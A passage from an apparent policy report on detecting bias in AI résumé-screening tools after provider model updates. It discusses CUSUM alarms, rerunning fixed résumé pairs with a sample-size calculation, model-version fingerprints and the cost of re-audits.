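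If the alarm sounded when the total reached about five, a fair tool would raise a false alarm for that cell roughly once in ten years, and the average delay after the update would be about 2.7 months. A lower threshold could cut the delay to 1.4 months, but with a false alarm every year. Monitoring 13 cells at the higher threshold would produce a false alarm in one of them about every nine months.

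These figures are valid only if the auditor knows the normal selection rate and has chosen the right size of drop to look for. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies CUSUM to gaps between patient groups in clinical prediction models, reports both the time between false alarms and the detection delay. An employer who adopts the method should report both too.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) updates estimates of disparate impact while a system is running, but assumes that the system's behaviour is stable. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner, 2022) provides confidence intervals for the ratio of two rates, and these intervals remain valid however often someone checks them. An employer could publish such an interval every month, but would need to start a new one after each known update to the tool to avoid mixing old and new behaviour.

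No method is guaranteed to catch a short-lived problem. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault like that harmed applicants from one group, the provider might fix it before enough of them had applied for any test to detect the harm.

### Rerunning the same résumés

A paired-résumé test can measure the effect of an update without waiting for new applicants. The auditor saves a set of résumé pairs and the tool's decisions on them, then submits the same pairs after each update. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a change of three percentage points in the gap between two groups, and 10% of pairs receive different decisions before and after the update. If the results of the two runs are independent, the approximate number of pairs for 80% power is:

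n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.10) / 0.03²

This gives about 1,750 pairs, or 3,500 requests, which would cost about $7 at the price *AgentFairBench* gave for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the auditor must test the old model before the provider shuts it down, and should run that test at least twice to learn how much the gap varies without an update.

A fixed set of résumés can become less informative over time. A stricter model may clearly reject all the borderline ones, which would hide any gap. If the set became public, a developer could also train a model to pass it. Adding some new résumés at each run would reduce both problems, as long as enough of the old ones remained for a fair comparison.

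Like other paired tests, a rerun cannot detect harm from a requirement that members of one group are less likely to meet. An employer that has kept past applications could also run them through the new version and calculate new impact ratios. If last year's 240 applicants from the cell and 2,400 from the reference group had selection rates of 30% and 50% under the new version, z would be 5.9. The employer would have this result within a day instead of after two and a half months. But it would need to check that privacy law and its promises to applicants allow this use of their data.

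### Version records and re-audits after updates

Facchini proposes that every response should identify the model that produced it, and that a model change should trigger a new audit. The record would include the name of the model requested, the name of the model used, and a fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the provider changes the system. The tables New York requires have no columns for this information.

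An employer could add a few words to each decision's record to identify the model, which would let an auditor calculate separate ratios before and after an update. But the model's name alone isn't enough, because Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose while the recorded name stayed the same. A fingerprint could reveal a change of version, but only if the provider updated it honestly. It might also change for many harmless reasons, such as a move to different hardware.

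A full audit after every change could be expensive. At the average rate in the first study by Chauvin and colleagues, an employer that audits once a year would need nearly twice as many audits, and a customer of Fireworks would need about three times as many. When each new audit began, the new version would have screened no real applicants. With three months' notice of a retirement, an employer could run the successor alongside the old model, and the cell in the example would gain about 60 applicants, enough to detect a ratio of 0.60 but not 0.70. With two weeks' notice, it would gain only nine or ten.

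A cheaper approach would be to rerun the résumé pairs and past applications whenever the fingerprint changes, a retirement notice arrives or a monitoring service sends an alert. The employer would then commission a full audit only if the gap between groups had changed. This would still miss problems that neither test covers, so it should only supplement the yearly audit.

The vendor is probably best placed to do the routine checks, because it controls the prompt and can run one set of résumés for all its clients. But it also has an interest in finding no bias, so an independent auditor could choose the résumés, keep some of them secret and review the results. The yearly audit would still need an independent auditor. Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, puts the city's penalties at $375 to $1,500 per violation.

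*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies test a provider's update before they adopt it, as they would with other software. An employer could do this for a successor model if the old one remained available during the tests, but not for an unannounced change, because the new version would already be screening applicants.

Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models, since a bias they share may survive an update. Such an audit could show that a preference for elite universities is common, but the funding ratios in the venture study ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. An employer would still have to test the version it uses to know how its own tool treats applicants.
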